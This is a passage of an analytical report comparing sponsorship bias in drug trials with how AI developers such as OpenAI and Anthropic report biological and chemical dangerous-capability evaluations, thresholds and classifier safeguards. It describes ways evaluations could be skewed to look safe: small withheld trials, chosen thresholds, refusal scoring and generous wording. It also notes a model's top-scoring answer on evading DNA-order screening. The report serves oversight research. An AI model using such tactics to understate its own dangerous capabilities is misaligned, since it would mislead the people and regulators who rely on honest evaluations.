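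Oostrom applied this comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug counted as sponsored if its maker or marketer had paid for the trial, employed one of the authors, or appeared in an author's declared interests. In trials where the antidepressant paroxetine was sponsored, an average of 47% of patients on the drug improved substantially, against 31% on a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials where it was not sponsored, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The difference between these advantages gives an estimated sponsorship effect of 14 points for paroxetine.

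To combine all the drugs, Oostrom estimated an equation of this form:

*y* = *α* + *β* × *Sponsor* + *γX* + *G* + *ε*.

Here *y* is the drug's advantage over the placebo or the weakest drug in the trial, and *Sponsor* is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not. *X* covers the publication date and the rating scale, and *ε* is the remaining random variation. *G* is a separate constant for each drug in each pairing, so the equation compares trials of Effexor against Prozac only with other trials of the same two drugs. *β* is the sponsorship effect.

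The estimate of *β* was 0.17 standard deviations, compared with an average advantage of 0.35, so a drug appeared about 49% more effective when its maker was involved. It was also 73% more likely to be the most effective treatment in its trial when its maker was involved. The increase in apparent effectiveness was 39% in comparisons between company-funded and independent trials, and 83% in comparisons among company-funded trials, where rival companies wanted opposite results.

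Oostrom's design is the strongest available for showing that sponsorship causes the difference, but companies did not choose at random which trials to fund. They tended to test a drug earlier in its commercial life, when results may have been unusually good. Adjusting for time since approval lowers the estimate from 0.17 to 0.14. Most of the result comes from the antidepressant trials, and there were too few antipsychotic trials to show a clear effect.

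### Where the bias enters

A company can favour its drug before a trial begins by choosing a weak comparison. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* describes an analysis of trials with unequal doses, in which the company's drug was usually given at the higher dose. Oostrom found that companies also tend to test their drugs against less effective competitors. A company can also favour its drug by choosing what to measure. Merck ran a trial to show that its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen, and the company's chief scientist described it as one of a group of "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant."

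When Oostrom compared the same pairs of drugs, however, differences in dosage, length of treatment and the kinds of patients enrolled explained only about 4% of the sponsorship effect. That estimate is imprecise (the range is −38% to 45%), and the published papers did not record everything that could matter, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

The evidence on unpublished trials is much stronger, because the FDA keeps a record of them. A company that wants approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, and the agency receives each trial's plan before the trial begins. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) used the FDA's records to update a 2008 study of 74 trials of older antidepressants. The FDA had judged that 37 of the 74 trials were not positive,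 and journals had reported only 4 of those 37 in a way that agreed with the FDA.

Antidepressants therefore looked more effective to doctors who relied on journals than to the FDA. The average benefit of the older antidepressants over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The difference varied widely between drugs. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the benefit in the FDA's data was 10% lower than in the journals for Prozac and 41% lower for nefazodone.

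Turner and colleagues found 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the trials were positive. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the other 15. They exaggerated the drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for older antidepressants, and the exaggeration disappeared when the analysis included only doses the FDA had clearly approved. Turner and colleagues credit new rules on registering trials and reporting results, but add that lawsuits and publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway.

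Since the companies had submitted all these trials for approval, the FDA's files cannot show whether independent researchers would have left fewer failures unpublished. In Oostrom's data, however, a good result raised the chance of publication much more for a sponsored drug than for an unsponsored one. Adding the known unpublished trials to the analysis cut the sponsorship effect by 20%. But many more trials were probably missing, since Oostrom had results for only 23% of 163 registered antidepressant trials. If three trials were missing for each one found, non-publication would explain between about 50% and 90% of the effect, depending on which trials the assumption covers. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

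Readers can miss a trial's main result even when the trial is published. The FDA considered two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine negative. A single article pooled the two trials and used a different method of handling patients who had dropped out, which made the combined result statistically significant. The abstract highlighted that result, and the disappointing results of the individual trials didn't appear until the fifth page of the results section.

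Such omissions are common. Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2008), in *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, compared FDA records with journal articles for drugs approved in 2001 and 2002. According to *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, they found that a quarter of the trials were unpublished and that the articles on the rest left out a quarter of the main outcomes.

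Finally, authors can report accurate numbers but draw a generous conclusion from them. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* found that the odds of recommending the new drug as the treatment of choice were 5.3 times as high in trials with for-profit funding as in those with nonprofit funding. Differences in the drugs' effectiveness or side effects did not seem to explain this. The Cochrane review likewise found that results and conclusions agreed less often in company-funded studies. Rising and colleagues compared the 99 conclusions that appeared in both the FDA's records and the journals, and found that nine had changed by publication, all in the new drug's favour.

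### Reports of harm

A drug's side effects resemble a model's dangerous capabilities more closely than its benefits do, because the company would rather not find them. There is less evidence of funding bias for side effects than for benefits, and it is less consistent. The Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found only four papers comparing harm results by funding. Company-funded studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable harm results, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true difference could go either way. The review rated this evidence as very low in quality.

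*Is there evidence for biased reporting of published adverse effects data* (Golder and Loke, 2008) reviewed six earlier comparisons. In one, covering 370 trials, company-sponsored trials reported side effects more completely than the others. Another, covering 504 studies of inhaled steroids, found no clear difference after adjusting for other factors. But for two products, company-funded studies found less harm. Golder and Loke concluded that funding might not be a major threat to the raw data on side effects.

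They were more worried about how authors interpreted the data. In four of the comparisons, authors with company funding were more likely to conclude that a drug was safe, even among studies that found a statistically significant increase in side effects. Animal research also gives reason to doubt that companies simply hide harm. *The relationship between risk of bias criteria, research outcomes, and study sponsorship* examined 112 animal studies of a class of diabetes drugs and found that industry-sponsored studies reported larger harms as well as larger benefits.

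Much information about harm fails to reach journals, whoever pays for the research. In *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies that compared journal articles with unpublished documents on the same trials. A median of 46% of the articles contained information on side effects, compared with 95% of the unpublished documents. Someone relying only on the articles would have missed a median of 64% of the individual side effects. Adding the unpublished data made estimates of risk more precise but usually did not change their direction much. Golder and colleagues did not compare funders. Journals' limits on length may explain some of the omissions.

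Study 329 shows how a company can record harms and still mislead readers. The trial tested paroxetine, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Paxil, in adolescents with depression. The 2001 article reporting the trial presented the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. Independent researchers later obtained the raw data and found that paroxetine had done no better than a placebo on any outcome the trial had specified in advance. They also found that the company had played down serious side effects, including self-injury and suicidal behaviour, some of which the article had labelled "emotional lability." The investigators had recorded these events, but outsiders could correct the published account only because they eventually got access to the data.

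### Stock, patents and royalties

The closest comparison in medicine to an AI developer with a share in discoveries would be researchers who own part of the drug they test. Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, looked at financial ties more broadly. They searched for payments and other ties between lead investigators and the drug's maker in a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013. Results were positive in 103 of the 132 trials with a tie (78%) and 33 of the 63 without one (52%). After adjustment for who had funded the trial, the odds of a positive result were 3.57 times as high when an investigator had a tie.

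The tie may not have caused the result, since a promising drug can attract both company money and the leading specialists who already advise the company. The study also grouped different kinds of ties. Consulting payments were the most common, received by 39% of the investigators, while 10% owned stock and 5% held a related patent. Other research on investigators' ties is inconsistent. *The ties that bind*, an editorial on Ahn and colleagues' study, points out that authors with ties often work on company-funded trials, which makes the two influences hard to separate. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 hand surgery trials, found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder.

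Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome*, separated the types of financial tie in 509 trials from three leading medical journals. In 81 trials, at least one author owned stock in the company that funded the work, and 61 of those (75%) had favourable results, compared with 40% of the remaining trials. After adjusting for the source of funding and other ties, the odds of a favourable result were 3.53 times as high with stock ownership (confidence interval 1.59 to 7.86). Neither company funding nor any other tie had a clear association with favourable results after adjustment.

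Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado suggest that stock differs from a fee because a good result can raise the share price, whereas the researcher keeps the fee whatever the result. A discovery stake differs from usage revenue in the same way. But 74 of the 81 trials had only company funding, so the adjustment rests on few comparisons, and they advise interpreting it with caution.

The study provides almost no evidence about royalties. An author declared royalties in only 8 of the 509 trials, and 3 of the 8 had favourable results. The interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.17 to 2.99, which is compatible with royalties making a favourable result much less likely or much more likely. The study's categories did not include milestone payments.

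The best-known case involving equity is the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. James Wilson, the director of the university's gene-therapy institute, had founded the company Genovo and owned shares in it. Genovo helped fund the institute and had rights to commercialize its discoveries, an arrangement much like a discovery stake. The FDA found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The university later settled the government's claims without admitting wrongdoing. Nobody has shown that the shares affected the researchers' decisions, and scientific ambition could also have made them reluctant to stop the trial.

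### From drug trials to dangerous-capability evaluations

Careless work usually hurts a drug company, because missed doses and inaccurate measurements make its drug harder to distinguish from a placebo, but it can help an AI developer that hopes to find no danger. Suppose a model enables 5% of novices to complete a dangerous task that none of them could complete alone. If 60 novices try the task with the model, there is about a 5% chance that nobody succeeds and the model looks harmless. With 20 novices, the chance is 36%. A developer that ran four trials of 20 people would have an 83% chance of getting at least one in which nobody succeeded, and it could publish that result and leave out the rest.

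Non-inferiority trials in medicine have a similar weakness. In these trials, a company tries to show that its drug is not meaningfully worse than an existing one, so anything that obscures a difference between the drugs can help the company. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* cites research in which company-funded trials were more likely to report favourable results, particularly when they used this design. Its own analysis of cardiovascular trials found no link between company involvement and the size of the benefit, but companies had funded 88% of the trials, which left few others for comparison.

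Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had files on them. No comparable archive exists for dangerous-capability evaluations, so outsiders cannot count the ones a developer leaves out, and the developer is less likely to be caught. Nutrition research also lacks such an archive, and *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* found that studies with ties to the meat industry were 16 times more likely to reach favourable conclusions about meat products. However, few of the studies had such ties, and nutrition research differs from drug research in many ways besides lacking an archive.

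An unpublished evaluation is weaker evidence of bias than an unpublished antidepressant trial, because the developer may have withheld it to avoid helping an attacker.

With these differences in mind, each route of bias has a likely counterpart in AI testing:

| Route in drug research | Possible counterpart in AI testing | How well the medical finding carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Weak comparison | Judging a model only against equally capable rivals, or giving testers too little time | Uncertain: the opportunity is greater in AI, but design explained little of Oostrom's effect |
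| Non-publication | Leaving an alarming trial out of the system card | Fairly well, but the missing results would be the positive ones |
| Selective outcomes | Reporting that few novices finished a task, but not that the model helped them with most of the steps | Fairly well, because an evaluation produces many scores and the developer chooses which to emphasize |
| Favourable wording | Describing a borderline score as safely below a threshold | Best, because it also appears in research on harms |

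Of the biases found in drug research, bias in interpretation applies best to AI developers, because they have so much freedom in judging their own results. A drug trial normally specifies its main outcome in advance, and the FDA makes its own judgment of the result, but OpenAI judges for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. If drug researchers who found a significant increase in side effects could still call a drug safe, a developer's staff could publish an accurate virology score and dismiss its significance. Oostrom's 49% describes the apparent benefit of psychiatric drugs, so it cannot be used to estimate the size of the bias in AI evaluations.

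The medical studies also mostly compare people who profit from a drug with people who do not. Even without a stake in discoveries, an AI developer is more like the drug's maker than like a university. The studies therefore give reason to distrust any developer's tests of its own products, but they provide much less evidence about whether a royalty would make those tests worse.

Two findings come closer to answering that question. Oostrom found a larger sponsorship effect for drugs with more prescriptions, which fits the idea that more money brings more bias, although exaggerated results may also have led to more prescriptions. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found that stock ownership mattered even after they adjusted for company funding. But staff at AI developers often already own shares in their employer, and a $4.75 million royalty would barely change the value of those shares.

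Test results also affect income less directly in AI. A failed trial of Effexor threatened the drug's sales, whereas an alarming result on a virology test reduces an AI developer's drug income only if it leads to restrictions that slow the drug research.

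## What developers report about biological and chemical capabilities

There is no public archive of dangerous-capability evaluations, so outsiders who want to know what an AI model can do in biology depend mostly on its system card, which the developer writes after running most of the tests itself. OpenAI's 2026 cards are detailed enough for a reader to follow how the company reached its conclusions. They are direct evidence of how OpenAI reports its results, but the company has no known stake in drug or chemical discoveries, so they cannot show how such a stake affects disclosure. They can still serve as a baseline for judging a developer that owns rights to drugs.

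### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety framework has a High tier for models that help novices and a Critical tier for models that help experts create new threats or work alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes four tests for each tier.

The tests for High measure practical laboratory knowledge, because OpenAI suspects that a lack of it is the main thing holding novices back. On three of the tests, a model crosses the threshold if it outscores about 80% of experts. On the virology test, for example, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%.

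| What the test measures | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because Astra declines some of the questions. A refusal counts as a wrong answer in the raw score, even though the model might have been able to answer correctly, so OpenAI also calculates a score that treats every refusal as correct. On the 60-question test of hands-on knowledge, this adds the equivalent of 16 correct answers and takes Astra over the threshold. OpenAI used the adjusted scores and counted Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests, instead of the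 two it would have counted with the raw scores.

A developer that wanted a less alarming result could defend using the raw scores, or it could drop the refused questions. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20, it scores 50% if refusals count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and 62.5% if they are left out. OpenAI published both figures it calculated and based its verdict on the more alarming one.

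As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, and noted that laboratory trials with people might eventually change that conclusion. It is also considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, because they may no longer distinguish between strong models. That is a sensible reason to replace a test, but retiring these two would shorten the series of comparable scores that an outsider would need to detect a change after a drug-discovery deal.

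Astra crossed none of the thresholds for Critical. OpenAI trains its models to refuse many tasks in this area, so for most of these tests it also ran a version without that training. The table gives the better of the two results.

| What the test measures | Source of the data | Threshold | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble well | Dyno Therapeutics | 0.600 | 0.528 |
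| Predicting how small changes affect a human protein | Velocity Bio | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting how viruses interact with host cells | An academic collaborator | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a virus of bacteria will evolve | An unpublished experiment | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

OpenAI relied much more on judgment to set these thresholds than those for High, because there is no group of experts whose scores it could copy. For the last three tests, it used internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that each threshold was difficult to set. If OpenAI had chosen 0.5 for the first test, Astra would have crossed it. That alone would not have settled the verdict, but a developer with a valuable gene-therapy royalty would have had a reason to find 0.6 more convincing. This is a prediction about motives, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that money influenced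 the threshold.

Some of the data also come from companies that work on medicines. Velocity Bio produces laboratory measurements for drug discovery, and a model that predicted those measurements well would be useful to the company's customers.

None of OpenAI's eight published tests covers chemistry. OpenAI says biological threats could be more severe, so it prioritizes them and uses the biological results to judge biology and chemistry together. Stakes in discoveries are best documented in chemistry, because Isomorphic's contracts are for small molecules. Chemistry is also the field where OpenAI's tests would reveal least about a change in a model's dangerous skills.

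### What outsiders found in the same models

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI included the results in the card. Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had recorded on it, but did worse than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of highly specialised biology (61.6% against 67.6%). SecureBio's virology score differs from both of OpenAI's, partly because SecureBio leaves out questions the model refused to answer.

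OpenAI's card also includes a result that a developer might have preferred to omit. On a test of evading the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders, a version of Astra without refusals gave the first response to earn full marks from SecureBio. The card reports that SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the approach would work in practice.

SecureBio published its own account of testing the next model in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio says it received access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered a final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The model scored about 61% on the virology test, far above the typical expert, but SecureBio saw mixed changes elsewhere and no distinct jump in biological ability. It also found that an early version, with its external filters off, refused only 2.1% of requests on the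 DNA-screening test, whereas earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI again chose High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations OpenAI used for High and Critical from "additional informational assessments." According to Turner, the biological material runs from page 7 to page 22 and includes exploratory tests he had not seen. One tests whether a model can invent new computational biology methods and grades the methods' accuracy and novelty separately. Another, from Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can complete alone.

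### GPT-Rosalind's launch and its safety document

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's biology model, is a good case for comparing what a developer tells customers with what it reports about risk. When OpenAI introduced the first version in April 2026, it claimed "the best performance" on tasks involving molecules, proteins, genes and disease (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind*). When it updated the model in June, it claimed broad gains in medicinal chemistry, quantitative biology, laboratory troubleshooting and tasks set by biology experts (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*).

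OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out with the update on 3 June. It has one section of tests for beneficial capabilities and another for dangerous ones. Both compare the new model with GPT-5.5, the general-purpose model OpenAI built it from.

| What the test measures | Section | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | Beneficial | 27.5% | 25.1% | +2.4 |
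| Genomics analysis | Beneficial | 21.6% | 20.4% | +1.2 |
| Applied life-science research | Beneficial | 63.4% | 58.8% | +4.6 |
| Predicting how changes to a lab procedure affect its result | Beneficial | 63.2% | 55.8% | +7.4 |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | Dangerous | 36.4% | 37.3% | −0.9 |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab protocols | Dangerous | 53.3% | 44.1% | +9.2 |
| Hands-on knowledge relevant to biological risk | Dangerous | 81.1% | 78.3% | +2.8 |
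| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Dangerous | 51.2% | 53.7% | −2.5 |
| Recognising which designed proteins bind to a target | Dangerous | 3.1% | 0.4% | +2.7 |
| Designing DNA that binds to regulatory proteins | Dangerous | 13.6% | 13.8% | −0.2 |

The biggest improvement in the document is on a test for dangerous capabilities. It measures much the same skill as the laboratory test in the beneficial section, the test in that section on which the model improved most. But the model got slightly worse at virology, which OpenAI had not specifically trained it on. Making a model better for drug research therefore doesn't raise every dangerous capability, and a developer might be able to keep some of its drug income while limiting what the model can do with viruses.

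OpenAI's launch claims are accurate but generous. GPT-Rosalind improved in all four areas OpenAI named, although it gained only 1.2 points in genomics. The larger change in genomics was that the model used 31% fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) put that reduction in its headline. The claim about laboratory troubleshooting depends on the choice of test, since the model improved on two such tests and got worse on two others.

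Both kinds of claim had the same date and a similar level of detail, but the safety results were harder to interpret because OpenAI gave thresholds for only two of the six tests for dangerous capabilities, the ones on proteins and DNA. The September card gives thresholds for what appear to be the other four tests, and by those GPT-Rosalind would have passed three, as Astra later did. OpenAI did disclose its conclusion that GPT-Rosalind was High, but without the missing thresholds readers could not tell how close the result had been. On hands-on knowledge, for example, the model scored 81.1%, barely above the later threshold of 80%.

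OpenAI put the medicinal chemistry test in the beneficial section, although it includes toxicity prediction, a dual-use skill. The section on dangerous capabilities nominally covers biology and chemistry, but all six of its tests are biological. The closest evidence on the risk of chemical misuse is therefore in the section on the product's benefits.

In the card, OpenAI also wrote that GPT-Rosalind matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every dangerous-capability test except virology, but the card's own figures show GPT-Rosalind scoring lower on two others, by about one question each. If anything, the mistake made the product look more capable.

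The thresholds for proteins and DNA changed too. The June card gave them as 50% for proteins and 80% for DNA, while the September card gave the thresholds OpenAI had used "in the past" as 30% and 90%, which would make the protein threshold easier to cross and the DNA threshold harder. GPT-Rosalind scored far below all four figures, so the difference didn't affect its verdict.

In September OpenAI also explained a flaw in the protein test. Each question offered five candidates, only one of which worked, and the model was not supposed to know how many did. Some unreleased versions learned this from a label left in the test's software. A model that knew this could guess correctly one time in five. GPT-Rosalind had four attempts at each question and needed only one success, so guessing at that rate would succeed about 59% of the time, more than June's 50% threshold. The flaw could only make a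 model look more dangerous, so disclosing it did OpenAI little harm.

SecureBio tested Astra, but the GPT-Rosalind card names no outside organization that tested that model, only some that supplied questions. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to approved customers and had built it from a model it had already assessed, which may explain the lighter testing. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-Rosalind not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, which would make an outside opinion more valuable.

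OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, covers dangerous capabilities more fully than the June version did. It includes all eight of the tests for High and Critical capability that OpenAI had used on Astra, and keeps three of June's four product benchmarks. If OpenAI acquired a stake in a customer's drugs, later versions could be compared with this one. If a later version had the same product benchmarks but fewer risk tests, the change would be hard to explain by a general shortage of time.

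### A scientific result after the safety card

A developer can also publish its most impressive biological results separately. On 24 November 2026, a week after the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported signs from laboratory tests that the models' proteins bound to five different targets. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, 35 of 322 small proteins designed by GPT-6.2 (10.9%) appeared to bind. Specialist biology tools still handled key steps, and a protein that binds is far from being a drug.

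In September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 0% on the flawed protein test. It would be unfair to conclude from the two percentages alone that OpenAI had reported no skill to governments and considerable skill to scientists. The results come from different models, and picking the one working protein from five close lookalikes is a different task from designing new proteins, a few of which work. OpenAI had also said it was retiring the test, and its September card included SecureBio's finding that Astra was the first model to produce plausible protein designs within the limits of another test.

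Still, a reader of the September card could easily have underestimated how soon laboratory results would follow. OpenAI had no known stake in any resulting drug, so ordinary research schedules can produce such a gap between the scientific news and the safety scores. Attributing a similar gap at another developer to its stake in discoveries would require further evidence.

### Anthropic before and after its drug purchase

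Anthropic is the better test of whether a stake changes reporting, because it released models before and after acquiring its two drug programmes in July 2026. In June it published a single system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as two forms of the same model. The general public got Fable, with extra safeguards in fields such as biology, while a few trusted partners got the more capable Mythos, without those safeguards.

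At the launch, Anthropic also claimed that a scientific model trained by Mythos 5, with only broad human guidance, had outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. Anthropic said it intended to publish the results in the coming months. In this case, the system card was available at the launch, but the full evidence for the promotional claim was not.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduced its assessment by stating that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Such a comparison can spare a developer much testing when a new model resembles one it has already studied. The risk is that a model that is no better overall can still be better in one area. For example, OpenAI considered GPT-Rosalind comparable to GPT-5.5 outside biology but clearly better within it.

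In August, after buying the muscle-disease programmes, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 "can now outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks" and could give operational support on others. This is direct evidence against the crudest version of the pessimistic view, in which a company with a drug to protect stops admitting what its model can do. It is weak evidence against subtler versions, because Anthropic made the statement while explaining why it had restricted the model, and the statement would also have appealed to drug companies waiting for access.

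Anthropic raised its published estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from very low to low for its models of 1 September, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It was therefore willing to publish a worse verdict on a subject that has little to do with its drugs. A few months of releases is not enough to show whether the biology chapters in its cards are becoming shorter or vaguer than the others.

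### Scores for transparency and for safety rules

Indexes that cover many companies offer a rougher comparison. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues placed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36 out of 100. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did, as well as some information that OpenAI did not.

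Google's parent, Alphabet, had already signed Isomorphic's royalty contracts with Lilly and Novartis before the 2024 edition appeared, while Anthropic and OpenAI had no known stakes in either year. Between the two editions, Google's score fell by 6 points, Anthropic's by 5 and OpenAI's by 14. These figures give no sign that the stake made Google less open than its closest rivals, but they are weak evidence for the sceptical view because most of the index does not concern dangerous capabilities, the questions changed between editions, and Google's contracts cover drug-design models rather than the general-purpose model that the index scored.

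Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. A model that has trained on the questions will score above its real ability, which makes a product look more useful and a danger look more serious. This is why OpenAI stresses that some of its biological tests use unpublished data. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI on this, because publishing the questions as proof would make them useless for future tests.

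The safety frameworks that set out how developers should act on these scores are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 54%. The paper suggests that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

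In many of the frameworks, the company says only that it "may consider" an important step or will act "as appropriate." Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often cannot predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its commitments. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. But they assessed what companies had written, not what they did, and a company with a vague framework can still test carefully and publish the results.

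Both studies predate Anthropic's drug programmes, so repeating them with the same questions would allow a before-and-after comparison. The answers about biological testing would be more useful for this than the totals.

### Firms that already earn milestones and royalties

Isomorphic and Insilico already have contracts that pay them for successful drugs, but comparing such firms with OpenAI would provide little evidence about the effect of royalties on disclosure. Even if they published no misuse assessments, the reason could be one of the several other ways they differ from OpenAI.

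Which tests are relevant depends partly on the kind of model. Isomorphic's drug-design system can't discuss a failed experiment, so OpenAI's four tests for High, which all consist of questions about laboratory work, would make no sense for it. OpenAI's tests of biological design suit specialised tools better, because such tools can be very good at those tasks. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-Rosalind's DNA designs beat those of Ledidi, a free design program, only 13.6% of the time. A specialised model can therefore deserve a misuse assessment even if it would fail every test meant for a chatbot.

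A developer's size and audience also affect what it discloses. A small company may have no staff to run safety evaluations, and a firm that uses its model only for its own projects and a few partners has no public release to write a system card for. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals published its 2022 warning in a scientific journal, so a count of system cards alone would not include it.

The law also treats these firms differently. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's rules on publishing safety frameworks apply to large frontier developers, and the European Union's rules apply to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A narrow drug-design model would probably fall outside both. If OpenAI reports more than a drug-design firm, it may be because the law requires it to.

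A fairer comparison for Isomorphic would be a drug-design firm of similar size and legal duties that earns only licence fees.

### No declaration of interest

Medical journals ask authors to declare their financial ties, and several of the studies of drug trials relied on those declarations. The Transparency Index includes a similar declaration in its first footnote, where Wan and colleagues disclose that one of them took a job at Google in October 2025, that they had finished scoring before then, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

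OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 does not state whether OpenAI has a financial interest in discoveries made with the model. Neither does the biological and chemical assessment in the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI may have had nothing to declare, since its chief executive said in February that it had no royalty deals, but readers cannot tell from the cards whether it had no interest or had one and did not declare it.

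Proposals for fuller disclosure can also overlook developers' financial interests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists information that developers should give about models they use within their own companies. Its examples cover capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, but not these interests. The paper is about AI that helps to build more AI, so drug research was outside its scope. It does suggest handling commercially sensitive facts by publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. A developer could use the same method to disclose a stake in antiviral drugs without publicly naming its partner.

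Anthropic did not disclose its purchase of Mithril until late October, so readers of its 1 September system card cannot have learned from it that the company assessing Claude's biological risks already owned two drug programmes.

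## Whom developers restrict and whom they exempt

Outsiders can see a developer's restrictions more easily than its tests, because blocked users notice and often complain, but the reasons for the restrictions are harder to see. A stake in discoveries could lead a developer to loosen restrictions that slow its drug research, or to restrict the public but exempt its partners, which would cost it little drug income. It could also give the developer a reason to keep a useful tool from rival drug companies. Concern about weapons can lead to some of the same restrictions, so the details and timing of a decision are better evidence of the developer's motive than whether access grew or shrank.

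### Claude Fable 5's biology blocks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Classifiers, small AI systems that screen requests and answers, sent each blocked question to a less capable Claude model, a switch Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic knew the classifiers would block many harmless requests. It accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Its tests indicated that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon "significant uplift."

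pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Anthropic was rerouting biological and chemical questions on a model it promoted for drug discovery. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic notified users when it rerouted a biology question but, as Fortune (2026) points out, not when it weakened Fable's answers about developing AI.

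On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. It had rewritten the rules that define a blocked topic, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Fable could now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology, and give clinicians more help. Anthropic still blocked research it considers dual-use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. It acknowledged that Fable was therefore not yet usable for professional drug development.

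Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If Fable had 1,000 fallbacks a day, 900 on elementary questions and 100 on research, an 85% cut to all of them would leave 150. The same cut to only the elementary ones would leave 235.

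Neither figure measures how many dangerous requests get through. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but did not give a miss rate. If the old classifier missed 1 dangerous request in 100 and the new one missed 5 in 100, users would notice only that fallbacks had become less common.

### The change beside Anthropic's drug programmes

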